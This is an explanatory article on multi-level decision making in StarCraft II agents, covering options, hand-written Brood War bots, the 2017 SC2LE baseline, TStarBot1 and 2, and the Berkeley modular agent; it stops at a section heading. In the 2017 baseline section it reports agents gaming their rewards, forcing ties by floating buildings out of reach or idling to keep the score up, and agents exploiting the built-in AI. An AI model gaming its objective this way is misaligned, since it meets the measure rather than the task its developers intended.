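# Multi-level decision making in StarCraft II agents: single networks, hierarchies and leagues of specialised policies

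## The game, its decisions, and StarCraft agents before 2018

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). Each player runs an economy and an army at the same time, without turns or pauses. Researchers have used the game to test artificial agents since 2017, because a program that plays it in full has to choose a strategy for the coming minutes while it steers dozens of units second by second. They have built such agents in two broad ways. Some train one neural network to choose every action, as DeepMind did in 2019 with AlphaStar, which has a separate network for each of the game's three races. Others divide the work among several networks or programs, for example one that builds the base and one that fights. Which approach works better depends partly on how the game's decisions affect one another, and therefore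 on its rules.

### How a game unfolds

In the usual one-against-one game, each player picks a race. Terran units are versatile. Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to produce. Zerg units are cheap and weak, so a Zerg player tends to win by numbers. Each player starts with a main building and a few workers, who gather minerals and vespene gas. The player spends these on more workers, buildings that produce soldiers, research that unlocks stronger units, and further bases. Each purchase leaves less for the others. A new worker pays for itself only over time, while a new soldier can defend the base at once. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that opened the game to machine-learning research.

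A "fog of war" hides everything beyond the sight of a player's own units and buildings, so players have to send scouts to find out what their opponent is preparing.

A Terran player has decided on a rush, an early attack meant to land before the Protoss opponent has a proper army. Two minutes after that strategic choice, a dozen marines (basic ranged soldiers) are crossing the map while the player orders more marines and a supply depot, without which the army cannot grow. Fifteen seconds later the marines near the enemy base, and the player must make a tactical choice between attacking together and sending a few round the back to cut off the retreat. After another fifteen seconds the fight starts. The Protoss zealots can strike only at close quarters, so the player has the marines fire, step back while their weapons reload, and fire again, giving new orders every second or so. Meanwhile the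 barracks at home finish their marines and stand idle until the player looks back and orders more. Fifteen seconds into the fight, a marine spots the building that lets a Protoss player train dark templar, soldiers who are invisible to anyone without a detector. The player must now reconsider the strategy while the fight continues, and either press on or pull back and spend resources on detection.

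*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) gives rough durations for these layers in the original game: about three minutes for a strategy, thirty seconds for a tactical plan, and one second for "reactive control", the handling of single units. A strategy limits which tactics make sense, and the tactics limit what each unit should do, but a discovery in battle can also overturn the plan above it. Players divide the game more coarsely into macro and micro. Macro is managing the economy, production and strategy, which gives a player a larger army when done well. Micro is steering individual units, mostly in battle, to keep that army alive for longer.

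A human does all this with one mouse and one view of the map. In the replays of human games that Vinyals and colleagues studied, 43% of all actions only moved the camera. People typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute, and professionals often spike above 500. Macro and micro are hard to separate in practice because they draw on the same minerals, units and limited time.

### What a learning agent has to solve

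A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to a choice of action. A reward is a number that the game returns after an action, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it gathers more reward over time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write the quantity to maximise, the value of a state s under a policy π, as an expected sum of future rewards:

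V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it doesn't need human opponents. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, trace the method from a 1995 backgammon program to the Go programs of the 2010s. Self-play has a known weakness in games like StarCraft. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, point out that most games contain rock-paper-scissors cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that ordinary self-play can then fail to settle on a strategy that holds up against all of them.

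The difficulty of the learning problem also depends on the action space, which is the set of actions the agent chooses from at each decision, and the horizon, which is the number of decisions over which it has to plan. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a time, and a game lasts about 80 moves. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft II player has roughly a hundred million choices at a single moment. An agent that acts 180 times a minute makes 5,400 decisions in a half-hour game. If it loses, the mistake may have been a building it put up 4,000 decisions earlier.

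### Options: deciding less often

Sutton and colleagues proposed a general way to shorten a long decision horizon. An option consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a stopping condition, which gives the probability of ending it in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option is available when a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob and turns it, and it ends once the door is open. A StarCraft option might be "attack the enemy's second base", available once the army has reached a certain size and over when the base falls or half the army is dead. A higher policy, the controller, chooses among options, and the chosen option's policy selects the individual actions. A macro-action, a fixed sequence of basic commands such as "build a barracks", is simpler because its steps don't change in response to what happens while it runs.

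The gain comes from how the controller learns. Suppose it starts option o in state s, the option lasts k steps and gathers discounted reward r, and it ends in state s′. The controller then corrects its estimate Q of how good that choice was:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α·[ r + γᵏ·max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the options available in s′. One correction carries information across all k steps. If the options in a half-hour game last thirty seconds each, the controller makes 60 decisions instead of 5,400.

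Sutton and colleagues showed how multi-step actions can speed up planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Their agent could move one cell at a time, slipping in a wrong direction a third of the time, or use ready-made options for walking from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single steps spread accurate values outward by one cell per round of computation, so most cells still had their starting value of zero after two rounds. Planning with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value in two rounds.

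The next experiment put the goal in the middle of a room. Hallway options end only in hallways, so planning with them alone could never fully solve the task, and an agent that learned with them alone did worse in the long run than one that also had single steps. In general, the best policy over a restricted set of options can match but never exceed the best policy over all actions. Keeping the single steps alongside the options removes this limit, though the larger set of choices can slow planning.

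The other drawback is that a controller that must wait for an attack to finish cannot turn the army round when raiders appear at home. Sutton and colleagues addressed this with interruption. At every step, the controller compares the value of carrying on with the value of choosing afresh, and switches when the fresh choice is worth more. They proved that an agent loses nothing by following this rule when its value estimates are right. However, the controller must look at the game at every step, which removes some of the saving in attention, though not in learning.

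### Four reasons to have several policies

Options divide an agent by time scale. A controller periodically chooses a sub-policy, which acts until the next choice. The controller and sub-policy play for the same side in the same game.

A division by function gives each policy a part of the game, such as base building or combat. These policies also cooperate within a game, and they may act at the same time, in which case the agent needs a way to divide minerals among them. The two divisions are easy to combine. Many hierarchical agents have a controller that decides, every few seconds, which of several functional sub-policies should act.

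Policies may also differ by race or strategy. A team can train a Terran specialist and a Zerg specialist, or one network for rushes and another for long games. Normally one of them takes the seat for the whole game and the rest stay out of it, so there is no cooperation. (If a controller swaps strategies in the middle of a game, the arrangement becomes a division by time scale.)

Policies can also specialise by their role in training. A developer may keep a population of agents, called a league, whose members play against one another. A main agent trains to beat everyone in the league, while an exploiter trains to find weaknesses in others. These policies meet only as opponents, and the finished agent plays humans without them. AlphaStar's specialised policies were of this sort, so its results are evidence about how to train a single network and only indirectly about whether several policies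 should play one side together.

### Measuring strength

The game ships with scripted opponents, the built-in AI, at ten levels of difficulty. The top three levels cheat by taking extra resources or seeing more than a player should. Chen and Ai explain in *SC2 League Prediction* that researchers like the built-in AI because it is consistent, fast to compute and challenging for a new method. It also follows hand-made rules, and Vinyals and colleagues warned at the outset that its strategies are narrow and easy to exploit. Chen and Ai report that later agents learned to exploit its weaknesses and now consistently beat even the hardest level. An agent can therefore have a perfect record at level 10 by relying on one trick that would not work twice against an attentive human.

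The other measure is the ranked ladder on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where people play one another. Each player has a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which works much like the Elo rating in chess. It rises with a win and falls with a loss, and rises more for beating a stronger opponent. According to the help pages for Blizzard's *StarCraft II*, only the result and the skill of the participants count, so an agent gains no rating points for clicking fast or destroying more units. Players are grouped into seven leagues: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. Blizzard's *Patch 3.4* made the ratings visible, split every league below Grandmaster into three tiers, and ranked Grandmaster by MMR alone. Grandmaster holds the top 200 players of a region, according to SC2API's *MMR Distribution*, so membership depends on a player's regional rank at a given time. The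 replays that Vinyals and colleagues collected had a mean MMR of 3,789, and fewer than 1% came from top players at Master level.

The ladder is a harder test of an agent than the built-in AI because opponents differ from game to game. But ladder testing is much slower and requires Blizzard's cooperation, so most academic teams have used the built-in AI instead.

### Brood War bots and their hand-written modules

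Hand-written programs could play complete games of StarCraft well before anyone could train one to do so. From 2010, researchers and hobbyists entered these bots in annual tournaments of Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game, using a programming interface that let their code command units directly. Ontañón and colleagues read the source code of seven of the bots and found that they used abstraction and divide-and-conquer. Abstraction stacks modules so that the decision of a higher module becomes the goal of the one below, and is a forerunner of division by time scale. Divide-and-conquer places modules side by side, each with its own job, and is a forerunner of division by function.

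UAlbertaBot, from the University of Alberta, combines layers of control with independent modules for separate tasks. Its production manager chooses what to make and passes construction orders to a building manager. Its combat manager commands squads, and separate code below it controls individual units in fights. Scouting and resource gathering have independent modules. A "game commander" coordinates the modules so that no two send contradictory orders to the same unit. Most of the bots followed a fixed script at the top level, but UAlbertaBot's production manager searched for near-optimal build orders, the sequences in which a player puts up the first buildings.

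The other six bots divided the problem differently. SPAR relied on abstraction alone, with a strategic module on top, a tactical one below it and two more to carry out the orders. AIUR mostly used divide-and-conquer, and at the start of each game it picked a "mood", such as rush or defence, that influenced its other decisions. The bots also differed in how they allocated shared resources. BTHAI gave resources to whichever module requested them first. BroodwarBotQ had groups bid for each unit according to how useful it would be to them and how important their task was. AIUR had a central module that decided how to spend the available resources and sent the others instructions on what to build. Ontañón and colleagues listed the integration of modules among the open problems of the field.

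The 2011 StarCraft tournament at AIIDE, a conference on AI for games, ran to 1,170 games. Skynet won 88.9% of its games, UAlbertaBot 79.4% and AIUR 70.3%. Each pair of these bots played 30 games, and Ontañón and colleagues found that the results formed a cycle. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19.

The bots did badly against people. The best of them ranked between D and D+ on a Brood War ladder where average amateurs ranked between C+ and B. After the 2011 tournament, Skynet lost 2–0 to Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who was years out of practice and would later lead DeepMind's StarCraft II work. Skynet nearly won the first game with an early attack, but then sent its zealots in one at a time instead of grouping them, and Vinyals recovered. In 2012 a leading Zerg player, Bakuryu, ran a few small, fast units round Skynet's base.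 Skynet's zealots and half its workers chased them in vain, which gave Bakuryu time to set up a second base. Each module may have been doing its job, since intruders do need chasing, but no part of the program weighed the chase against the larger state of the game.

Much of these bots' trouble came from hand-written scripts that did not adapt, so their defeats do not show that dividing the problem into modules was a mistake. The three strongest bots hardly changed their openings from one opponent to the next. Ontañón and colleagues also noted that splitting the problem had worked better in practice than attacking it with one method, but that comparison is weak too, since the few single-method systems never aimed at near-human play. In 2013 no learned agent, modular or single-method, could play the whole game well.

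### The 2017 baseline

In August 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released SC2LE, the StarCraft II Learning Environment. It lets a program start games, receive observations and send actions. The release also included a large set of human replays and a first test of a standard learning algorithm.

SC2LE offers two interfaces. With raw actions, a program commands units directly by their identifiers and receives information about all visible units at once. With screen actions, it selects units and clicks on points within a limited view, as a human would. Vinyals and colleagues ran their experiments with screen actions. The agent received its view as a stack of simplified maps, showing for example terrain height, unit types and hit points, plus a coarse map of the whole world. Each action combined one of about 300 functions, such as "move", with its arguments, such as a point on the screen. The agent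 acted once every 8 game frames, or about 180 times a minute, which is comparable to an intermediate player's pace.

The algorithm was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which had done very well on Atari games and other tasks. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. After 40 steps, about 14 seconds of game time, the learner adds the rewards it has received to its current estimate of the reward still to come. If the total is higher than it had predicted, it makes the actions it took more likely, and otherwise less likely. A small bonus for randomness encourages it to try new actions. The learner ran 64 such processes in parallel. Vinyals and colleagues tested three network designs: one carried over from Atari, one that kept the spatial layout of the map intact, and one that added a memory to the spatial design. They ran 100 trials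 of each with different settings. Each trial lasted 600 million steps, close to seven years of play at the game's faster speed.

In the full game, the agent never beat the built-in AI at its easiest level. Both sides played Terran on a single map, and a game was declared a tie after thirty minutes.

Both versions of the reward failed. When only the final result counted, none of the agents found a workable strategy. The most successful one learned to force ties by lifting its Terran buildings into the air and moving them out of reach, so the weak opponent could not destroy them in time. In the other version, the reward was the game's running score, which rises as workers mine and falls when units die. Most of these agents learned to build nothing and leave their first workers to mine undisturbed. Spending minerals on a building doesn't change the score, and a careless click can stop a worker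 from mining, so doing nothing was the easiest safe way to improve on random play.

The same designs did much better on seven mini-games, short practice tasks with their own maps and rewards. The scores below are means for random play, the best of the three trained designs on each task, a novice-level game tester at DeepMind, and a Grandmaster.

| Mini-game | What the agent must do | Random play | Best A3C agent | DeepMind tester | Grandmaster |
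|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | Walk one marine to a marker | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | Pick up scattered minerals with two marines | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Explore and kill scattered enemies | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | Win a battle with nine marines | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | Win a battle against a different mix of enemies | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
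| CollectMineralsAndGas | Grow an economy | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | Build up a base and train marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents matched or beat the tester on three tasks that involved only moving and fighting. They did worse than the tester on one combat task and on BuildMarines, which Vinyals and colleagues considered the closest task to the full game. To train a marine in BuildMarines, the agent must first mine minerals, build a supply depot and then build a barracks. The best trained agent averaged 6 marines, compared with the tester's 138. A baseline that tried many untrained random networks and kept the best one averaged 8.

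These scores encouraged the idea of dividing the game, since a learner that failed at the full game could manage some of its parts. But the comparison favoured the parts, because every mini-game gave frequent rewards for the skill it tested, and some, including BuildMarines, also limited the available actions. The full-game failure also did not show that a single network could not play StarCraft II, since the experiment had no divided agent for comparison and there were several other possible causes. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), one was the interface, which breaks play down into single mouse clicks and makes learning and search much harder. The networks also chose an action and the place to click independently, so the choice of a point on the screen did not depend on whether the agent was about to attack or to build.

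Vinyals and colleagues had more success with imitation. They trained networks on 800,000 human games to predict the player's next action. The networks picked the right function about 38% of the time, compared with 4% for an untrained network, but they picked the exact screen position of the click only about 10% of the time. Position accuracy was slightly higher when the network's choice of position depended on its choice of function. When an imitation network played the full game, it built army units, and it built more of them if it had been trained on more replays. It did better than all the reinforcement learning agents had done on BuildMarines, even though it was playing the unrestricted game. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that future agents should start from human play and then improve by reinforcement learning on the outcome of the game.

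## 2018: agents built from separate modules and hand-written macro-actions

The 2017 agents had to learn everything, from mouse clicks to strategy, by trial and error. In 2018 several groups simplified the problem by writing part of the solution themselves. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, built two agents, TStarBot1 and TStarBot2. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent from five modules, two of them run by neural networks. All three agents played Zerg against Zerg, mostly on Abyssal Reef, the map where the agents of Vinyals and colleagues had won no Terran games.

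### TStarBot1: one network choosing among hand-written actions

The macro-action "build a Roach Warren" shows how much the Tencent team left for the network to learn. A Roach Warren lets a Zerg player produce roaches, a sturdy ground unit. A person soon learns from the game's own descriptions that a drone, the Zerg worker, turns into the building, and that roaches then hatch from larvae for 75 minerals and 25 gas each. An agent has to discover every such rule by trial and error, and Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *TSTARBOTS*, count thousands of them in the game.

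A player who knows the rules still has to decide when to build, which drone to use and where to put the building. Sun and colleagues argue that only the timing has much effect on the result. Any drone will do, and the location hardly matters as long as the building is near the base and isn't part of its defence. But the location is hard for a network to choose, because it has to pick one point out of thousands.

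In TStarBot1 the network decides only when to build a given structure. Hand-written code then picks a random drone and a random valid position and sends the order through raw actions, so the network doesn't have to learn where to click. A table of costs and prerequisites rules out the action whenever the player lacks the resources or a required building.

Sun and colleagues wrote 165 macro-actions of this kind:

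| Category | Number | Example | What the code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 13 | Build a Roach Warren | Which drone, and where |
| Unit production | 22 | Produce a drone | Which unit to produce it from |
| Upgrades | 27 | Research burrowing | Which unit or building does the work |
| Harvesting | 3 | Collect gas | Which workers to send |
| Combat | 100 | Units in zone B attack zone D | Every unit's movements and targets |

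For combat, Sun and colleagues split the map into nine zones and added a tenth that covers all of it, which gives 10 × 10 orders. Each order sends the units in one zone to another, where they attack any enemies or, if there are none, gather and wait. In a fight, each unit fires at the closest enemy and runs away when its health is low. These rules respond to the battle, so the combat macro-actions are closer to hand-written options than to fixed sequences. To speed up learning, the researchers kept only three of the hundred combat orders in their experiments, so the agent they tested chose among 68 actions.

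The network was also simple. It received the player's resources, unit counts and recent actions, but no map. It chose one macro-action every 32 game frames (about two seconds), or 300 to 1,200 times per game. Its only reward was the result of the game, a signal that had been too sparse for the 2017 agents.

In each training game, the agent played the built-in AI at a level drawn at random from 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10. Sun and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms. DDQN (double deep Q-learning) estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of actions, as A3C does, but limits how far one update can move them. A cluster with 3,840 CPUs ran the games and a single GPU updated the network. After one to two days, the agent could beat every level most of the time. With PPO, it reached a 75% win rate against level 2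 after about 60,000 games, level 6 after 1.6 million and level 10 after 7 million.

The easy opponents in this mixture probably mattered, because they gave an inexperienced agent some wins to learn from. There is similar evidence from LastOrder, a Brood War bot of the same year. In *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2018) trained it to choose among 54 hand-written macro-actions against a fixed set of other bots. One of these, Ximp, defends well early and then attacks with the strongest Protoss aircraft. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, LastOrder's win rate against Ximp stayed near zero throughout training. Xu and colleagues fixed this by basing the final reward on the score at the end of the game, so that a narrow defeat was worth more than a heavy one.

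LastOrder also shows a drawback of learning only the macro level, since training cannot improve the scripts that carry out the macro-actions. It won 83% of 8,000 games against the 28 bots of the 2017 AIIDE tournament, which it had also trained against, but finished 11th of 25 in the 2018 tournament. Xu and colleagues attributed some of its defeats there to a lack of Terran bots in training and others to opponents with better micro, against whom a good choice of macro-actions was not enough.

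### TStarBot2: two tiers of rules

Sun and colleagues saw several limits in TStarBot1. Its single controller could not order a building and an attack in the same decision. It received the same information whether it was choosing an upgrade or an attack, and it had no control over individual units. TStarBot2 removes these limits by dividing the work among six modules in two tiers, a design inspired by UAlbertaBot.

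The upper tier has a module for combat strategy and one for production strategy. The lower tier has modules for combat, scouting, resources and building. Modules in the same tier can act at the same time. The modules share information through a blackboard, a store that holds the current observation, lists of the player's workers and bases, enemy units that scouts have found, and queues of commands from the upper tier.

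To get a Roach Warren, the production module queues it, adds any missing prerequisites and waits until there are enough resources. It then chooses a base for the building. The building module takes a drone from that base and turns the drone into a Roach Warren at a suitable position. Meanwhile, the combat strategy module may be sorting units into squads and posting an order such as "attack the nearest enemy base", which the combat module translates into commands for each unit. The combat module has special routines for different units, such as making weakened roaches burrow underground and escape to recover.

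Each module runs on hand-written rules. Sun and colleagues wrote that the controllers should ideally be trained, separately or together, but that training a hierarchy is harder, so they first tested the structure without learning.

Their work on TStarBot2 also showed that placement is not always trivial. They tried several layouts for the first six spine crawlers, which are Zerg defensive buildings, and found that the layout affected whether the agent survived an early rush. They settled on a diamond. TStarBot1's code placed spine crawlers at random, and its network could not learn a better placement. Whoever writes the macro-actions has to judge in advance which decisions are safe to hide from the network, and that judgement can be right for some buildings and wrong for others.

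### What the TStarBots' results show

The table shows win rates in per cent, counting a tie as half a win. Each TStarBot1 figure comes from 200 games and each TStarBot2 figure from 100, all played under fog of war.

| Built-in AI | Random macro-actions | TStarBot1, DDQN | TStarBot1, PPO | TStarBot2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
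| Level 4 | 0 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Level 6 | 0 | 98.3 | 99 | 99 |
| Level 7 | 0 | 97 | 90 | 99 |
| Level 8 (sees the whole map) | 0 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Level 9 (extra resources) | 0 | 95.8 | 97 | 98 |
| Level 10 (the hardest) | 0 | 71.8 | 81 | 90 |

In the table, an agent that picked macro-actions at random lost every game from level 2 upwards, so the trained network had learned a substantial amount about when to use each one. Sun and colleagues did not train the same network without macro-actions, so the table does not show how much the macro-actions helped it learn. Comparing their results with the 2017 experiment does not isolate this effect either, because they also changed the race, the interface, the algorithm and the opponents.

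Against the built-in AI at level 10, TStarBot2 won 90% of its games, while TStarBot1 won 81% when trained with PPO. In an informal test between the two, however, TStarBot1 always won, because it attacked early with zerglings, the cheapest Zerg soldiers, and TStarBot2 had no strategy for defending against a rush.

In informal games against human players ranked Platinum to Diamond, TStarBot1 won 2 of 11 and TStarBot2 won 2 of 9. TStarBot1 lost consistently once a human noticed that it tended to use the zergling rush. Sun and colleagues blamed this on a lack of variety in its training opponents and the difficulty of discovering advanced units, which need a long chain of earlier buildings. They suggested self-play as a remedy.

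TStarBot1 and TStarBot2 differ in too many ways for their results to show whether a hierarchical agent is better than a flat one. TStarBot1 learned its strategy, while TStarBot2 followed rules written by experts, had better unit control and could do several things at once. TStarBot2's advantage at level 10 might come from the hierarchy, the expert rules or the micro routines, and its defeats by TStarBot1 might come from a single missing rule. A fair test would keep everything else the same, for example by training networks within TStarBot2's structure and comparing them with one network that has the same units, information and routines.

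The 2018 agent in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* used macro-actions mined from human replays rather than written by hand. Members of the Tencent team later dropped macro-actions altogether when Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, gave their agent an action space like AlphaStar's. But the division between high-level decisions and their execution survives in *JEV-Star* (2026), where an agent chooses commands such as "expand" or "attack" and local game code places buildings and issues the low-level orders.

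### The Berkeley agent: modules that propose, a scheduler that orders

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the Berkeley agent five modules:

| Module | Responsibility | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Worker management | Keep workers spread efficiently over the bases | Script |
| Build order | Choose which unit or building to produce | Learned network, every 5 seconds |
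| Tactics | Choose where to send the army | Learned network, every 10 seconds |
| Micromanagement | Control units in battle | Script |
| Scouting | Find the enemy and estimate its forces | Script, plus a network that predicts enemy positions |

The modules send macro-actions to a scheduler, which puts them in order because the agent uses screen actions under a limit on actions per minute. The scheduler cycles through the modules and carries out the oldest proposals, without making strategic choices as a controller would. An updater translates each macro-action into clicks, keeps a record of what has happened off screen and passes messages between modules. For example, when the build-order module plans a new base, it can send a message to the tactics module, which may send troops to protect the base.

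The build-order module plays a fixed opening for the first two minutes and then hands over to its network. The network chooses what to produce and, for most units, whether to make 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, based on the player's resources, the player's unit and building counts, and the enemy's unit counts. If it chooses roaches and the player has no Roach Warren, the code builds one, so the code also sets the timing of the building, which TStarBot1 had left to its network. The tactics network receives simplified maps of both armies, picks one point on the map and sends the whole army there.

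Lee and colleagues found that a reward for the result alone made learning slow. They used supply instead, the share of the population limit that a player's units take up. If d is the agent's supply minus the enemy's, the reward at step t is the change in that difference:

r_t = d_t − d_(t−1)

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total equals the difference in supply at the end of the game. Producing units and killing enemy units both raise the reward, so the do-nothing strategy of the 2017 score-driven agents would earn little. Supply is still a proxy for victory, and an agent could score well with a large army that never destroys all the enemy's buildings.

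The two networks trained by self-play, using A3C on 18 parallel CPU workers, a tiny fraction of the computing power Tencent used. After every 3 million steps, the program added a copy of the agent to a pool, and each new game drew an opponent from the pool at random. The pool started with one random agent and several scripted ones, each specialising in a different army. The Berkeley agent played the built-in AI only in the final test, whereas TStarBot1 had trained against several of the levels it was tested on. The Berkeley agent's results are therefore better evidence that it had learned something general, even though its win rates were lower.

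Lee and colleagues switched off the fog of war for training and for most tests, on both sides. They then tried the agent on two maps it had never played and on its training map with the fog restored. Each figure is a win rate in per cent over 100 games:

| Built-in AI | Abyssal Reef (training map) | Darkness Sanctuary | Acid Plant | Abyssal Reef with fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 84 | 85 | 78 | 94 |
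| Level 5 | 86 | 79 | 81 | 92 |
| Level 6 | 58 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| Level 7 | 29 | 22 | 30 | 60 |

The agent lost an average of 6 points against level 5 on the new maps, one of which has four possible starting positions. Lee and colleagues credit the agent's design features for keeping the loss small, but they did not test versions without them. The tactics network, for example, applies the same calculation to every part of the map, so it treats an army in one corner much like an army in another.

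With the fog of war on, the agent had to rely on scouts and on its estimates of enemy forces, yet its win rate rose by an average of 9.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that its networks coped better with incomplete information than the built-in AI, which also lost its full view. Since the fog changed the game for both players, the gain does not mean that the agent played better with less information. Its win rate doubled against level 7 but fell against level 6.

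### Alternating against joint training

Lee and colleagues also compared ways to train two networks that play for the same side. Joint training updated both networks at once, while alternating training updated one with the other fixed and then swapped them. In some runs, they first trained a network with a scripted partner. In the fullest version, they first trained the build-order network with scripted tactics and the tactics network with a scripted build order that made only roaches. They then combined the two networks, trained the build-order network with the tactics network frozen, and finally did the reverse.

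| Training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, no head start | 79 | 66 | 13 | 12 |
| Alternating, pretrained tactics | 84 | 73 | 17 | 8 |
| Alternating, pretrained build order | 86 | 81 | 38 | 24 |
| Alternating, both pretrained | 84 | 86 | 58 | 29 |
| Joint, no head start | 52 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| Joint, pretrained build order | 60 | 31 | 9 | 7 |

With a pretrained build order, alternating training won 81% of games against level 5, and joint training won 31%. Without pretraining, they won 66% and 25%. Lee and colleagues repeated each procedure with three random seeds in a revised version of the paper and got similar results. With the pretrained build order, alternating training won 81% (with a spread of 5 points) and joint training won 35% (with a spread of 9 points), so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

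A scripted agent with a fixed plan to make roaches won 35% of its games against level 5, and one with a fixed plan to make mutalisks (fast flying units) won 64%. The jointly trained networks did no better than these scripts. An agent whose two networks were pretrained and then trained in alternation won 86%.

### Why partners that learn together can get in each other's way

Lee and colleagues had expected this outcome, because a frozen partner keeps the learner's experience stable. The problem they were avoiding is called non-stationarity. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps leading to the same spread of consequences. That holds for the rules of StarCraft II, but a network that controls only the tactics experiences more than the rules. Its partner's choices are part of its environment. If a is the tactical action, b the build-order action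 and P the rules of the game, the tactics network faces these probabilities for the next state s′:

P_tactics(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_build(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

P never changes, but each update to the build-order network changes π_build and therefore the left-hand side. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect on rewards, which also depend on every agent's actions. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change in teammates' policies can alter an agent's effective environment even when the actual environment stays the same.

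Suppose an attack at minute four wins 70% of games if the build-order network has made early zerglings, and 20% if it has made workers instead. While the build-order network makes zerglings in 80% of games, the tactics network learns that the attack wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60% of the time. The build-order network then learns that workers give an advantage later in the game, and makes zerglings in only 20% of games. The attack now wins 30% of the time, half the tactics network's estimate. By the time the tactics network has learned to attack later, the build-order network has been learning from games full of failed early attacks and may have changed its strategy again.

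Papoudakis and colleagues give the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which each player keeps adapting to the other's latest habit. Partners share a goal, so they have no reason to outwit each other, but they can still keep adjusting to habits the other has already dropped.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that when the other agents stay fixed, the learner faces an ordinary stationary problem. If each update improves the learner by enough to outweigh its errors, the shared score never falls from one update to the next.

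Agents that learn one at a time can get stuck on a second-best plan even if their score never falls. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Different choices carry a penalty of 2, two zeros a penalty of 1, and two ones no penalty. In StarCraft, 0 might stand for an early army and an early attack, and 1 for a late army and a late attack. If both agents start at 0, they stay there, because either one switching alone would raise the penalty from 1 to 2. The order of learning can also matter. If the first agent starts at 1 and the second at 0, the first would switch to 0 if it learned first, and both would be stuck there. If the second learned first, it would switch to 1 and they would reach the best plan.

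The Berkeley results loosely fit this picture. Pretraining both networks before alternating training raised the win rate against level 5 from 66% to 86%, so the starting point made a large difference, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. Joint training could in principle escape such a trap because both networks can change at once, but in these experiments its instability outweighed any benefit.

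Joint training may also have done badly because Lee and colleagues used no method designed for cooperating learners, which they left for future work. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one such method, the centralised critic. During training, a shared network receives every agent's observations and actions and estimates how good they are together, so it can account for changes in a partner's behaviour. During play, each agent still chooses its actions from its own observations. The 81% against 31% result is evidence against updating two networks at once without such a method, but a better joint method might have done as well as separate training.

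TStarBot1 had only one learned policy. The scripts that carried out its actions and the built-in AI it trained against were both fixed, so it did not have to adapt to other policies that were still learning. A single-network agent also has no separate policies learning within it, because each update adjusts its building and fighting choices together. In self-play, however, its opponent keeps changing.

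## 2018: a controller that chooses between learned sub-policies

The Berkeley agent used a fixed scheduler to order the proposals of its two networks. Also in 2018, Zhen-Jia Pang and colleagues at Nanjing University described a hierarchical agent in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*. It has two sub-policies, one for the base and one for battle, and a third network, the controller, decides which of them acts next. Training took days on a single machine with 48 CPU threads and 4 GPUs, whereas TStarBot1 had used 3,840 CPUs.

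In the group's simplified version of the game, the agent always played Protoss against a built-in Terran AI on Simple64, one of the smallest maps. The agent could not build more bases, and its army consisted of zealots and stalkers, the two basic Protoss soldiers.

### How the agent divides a game

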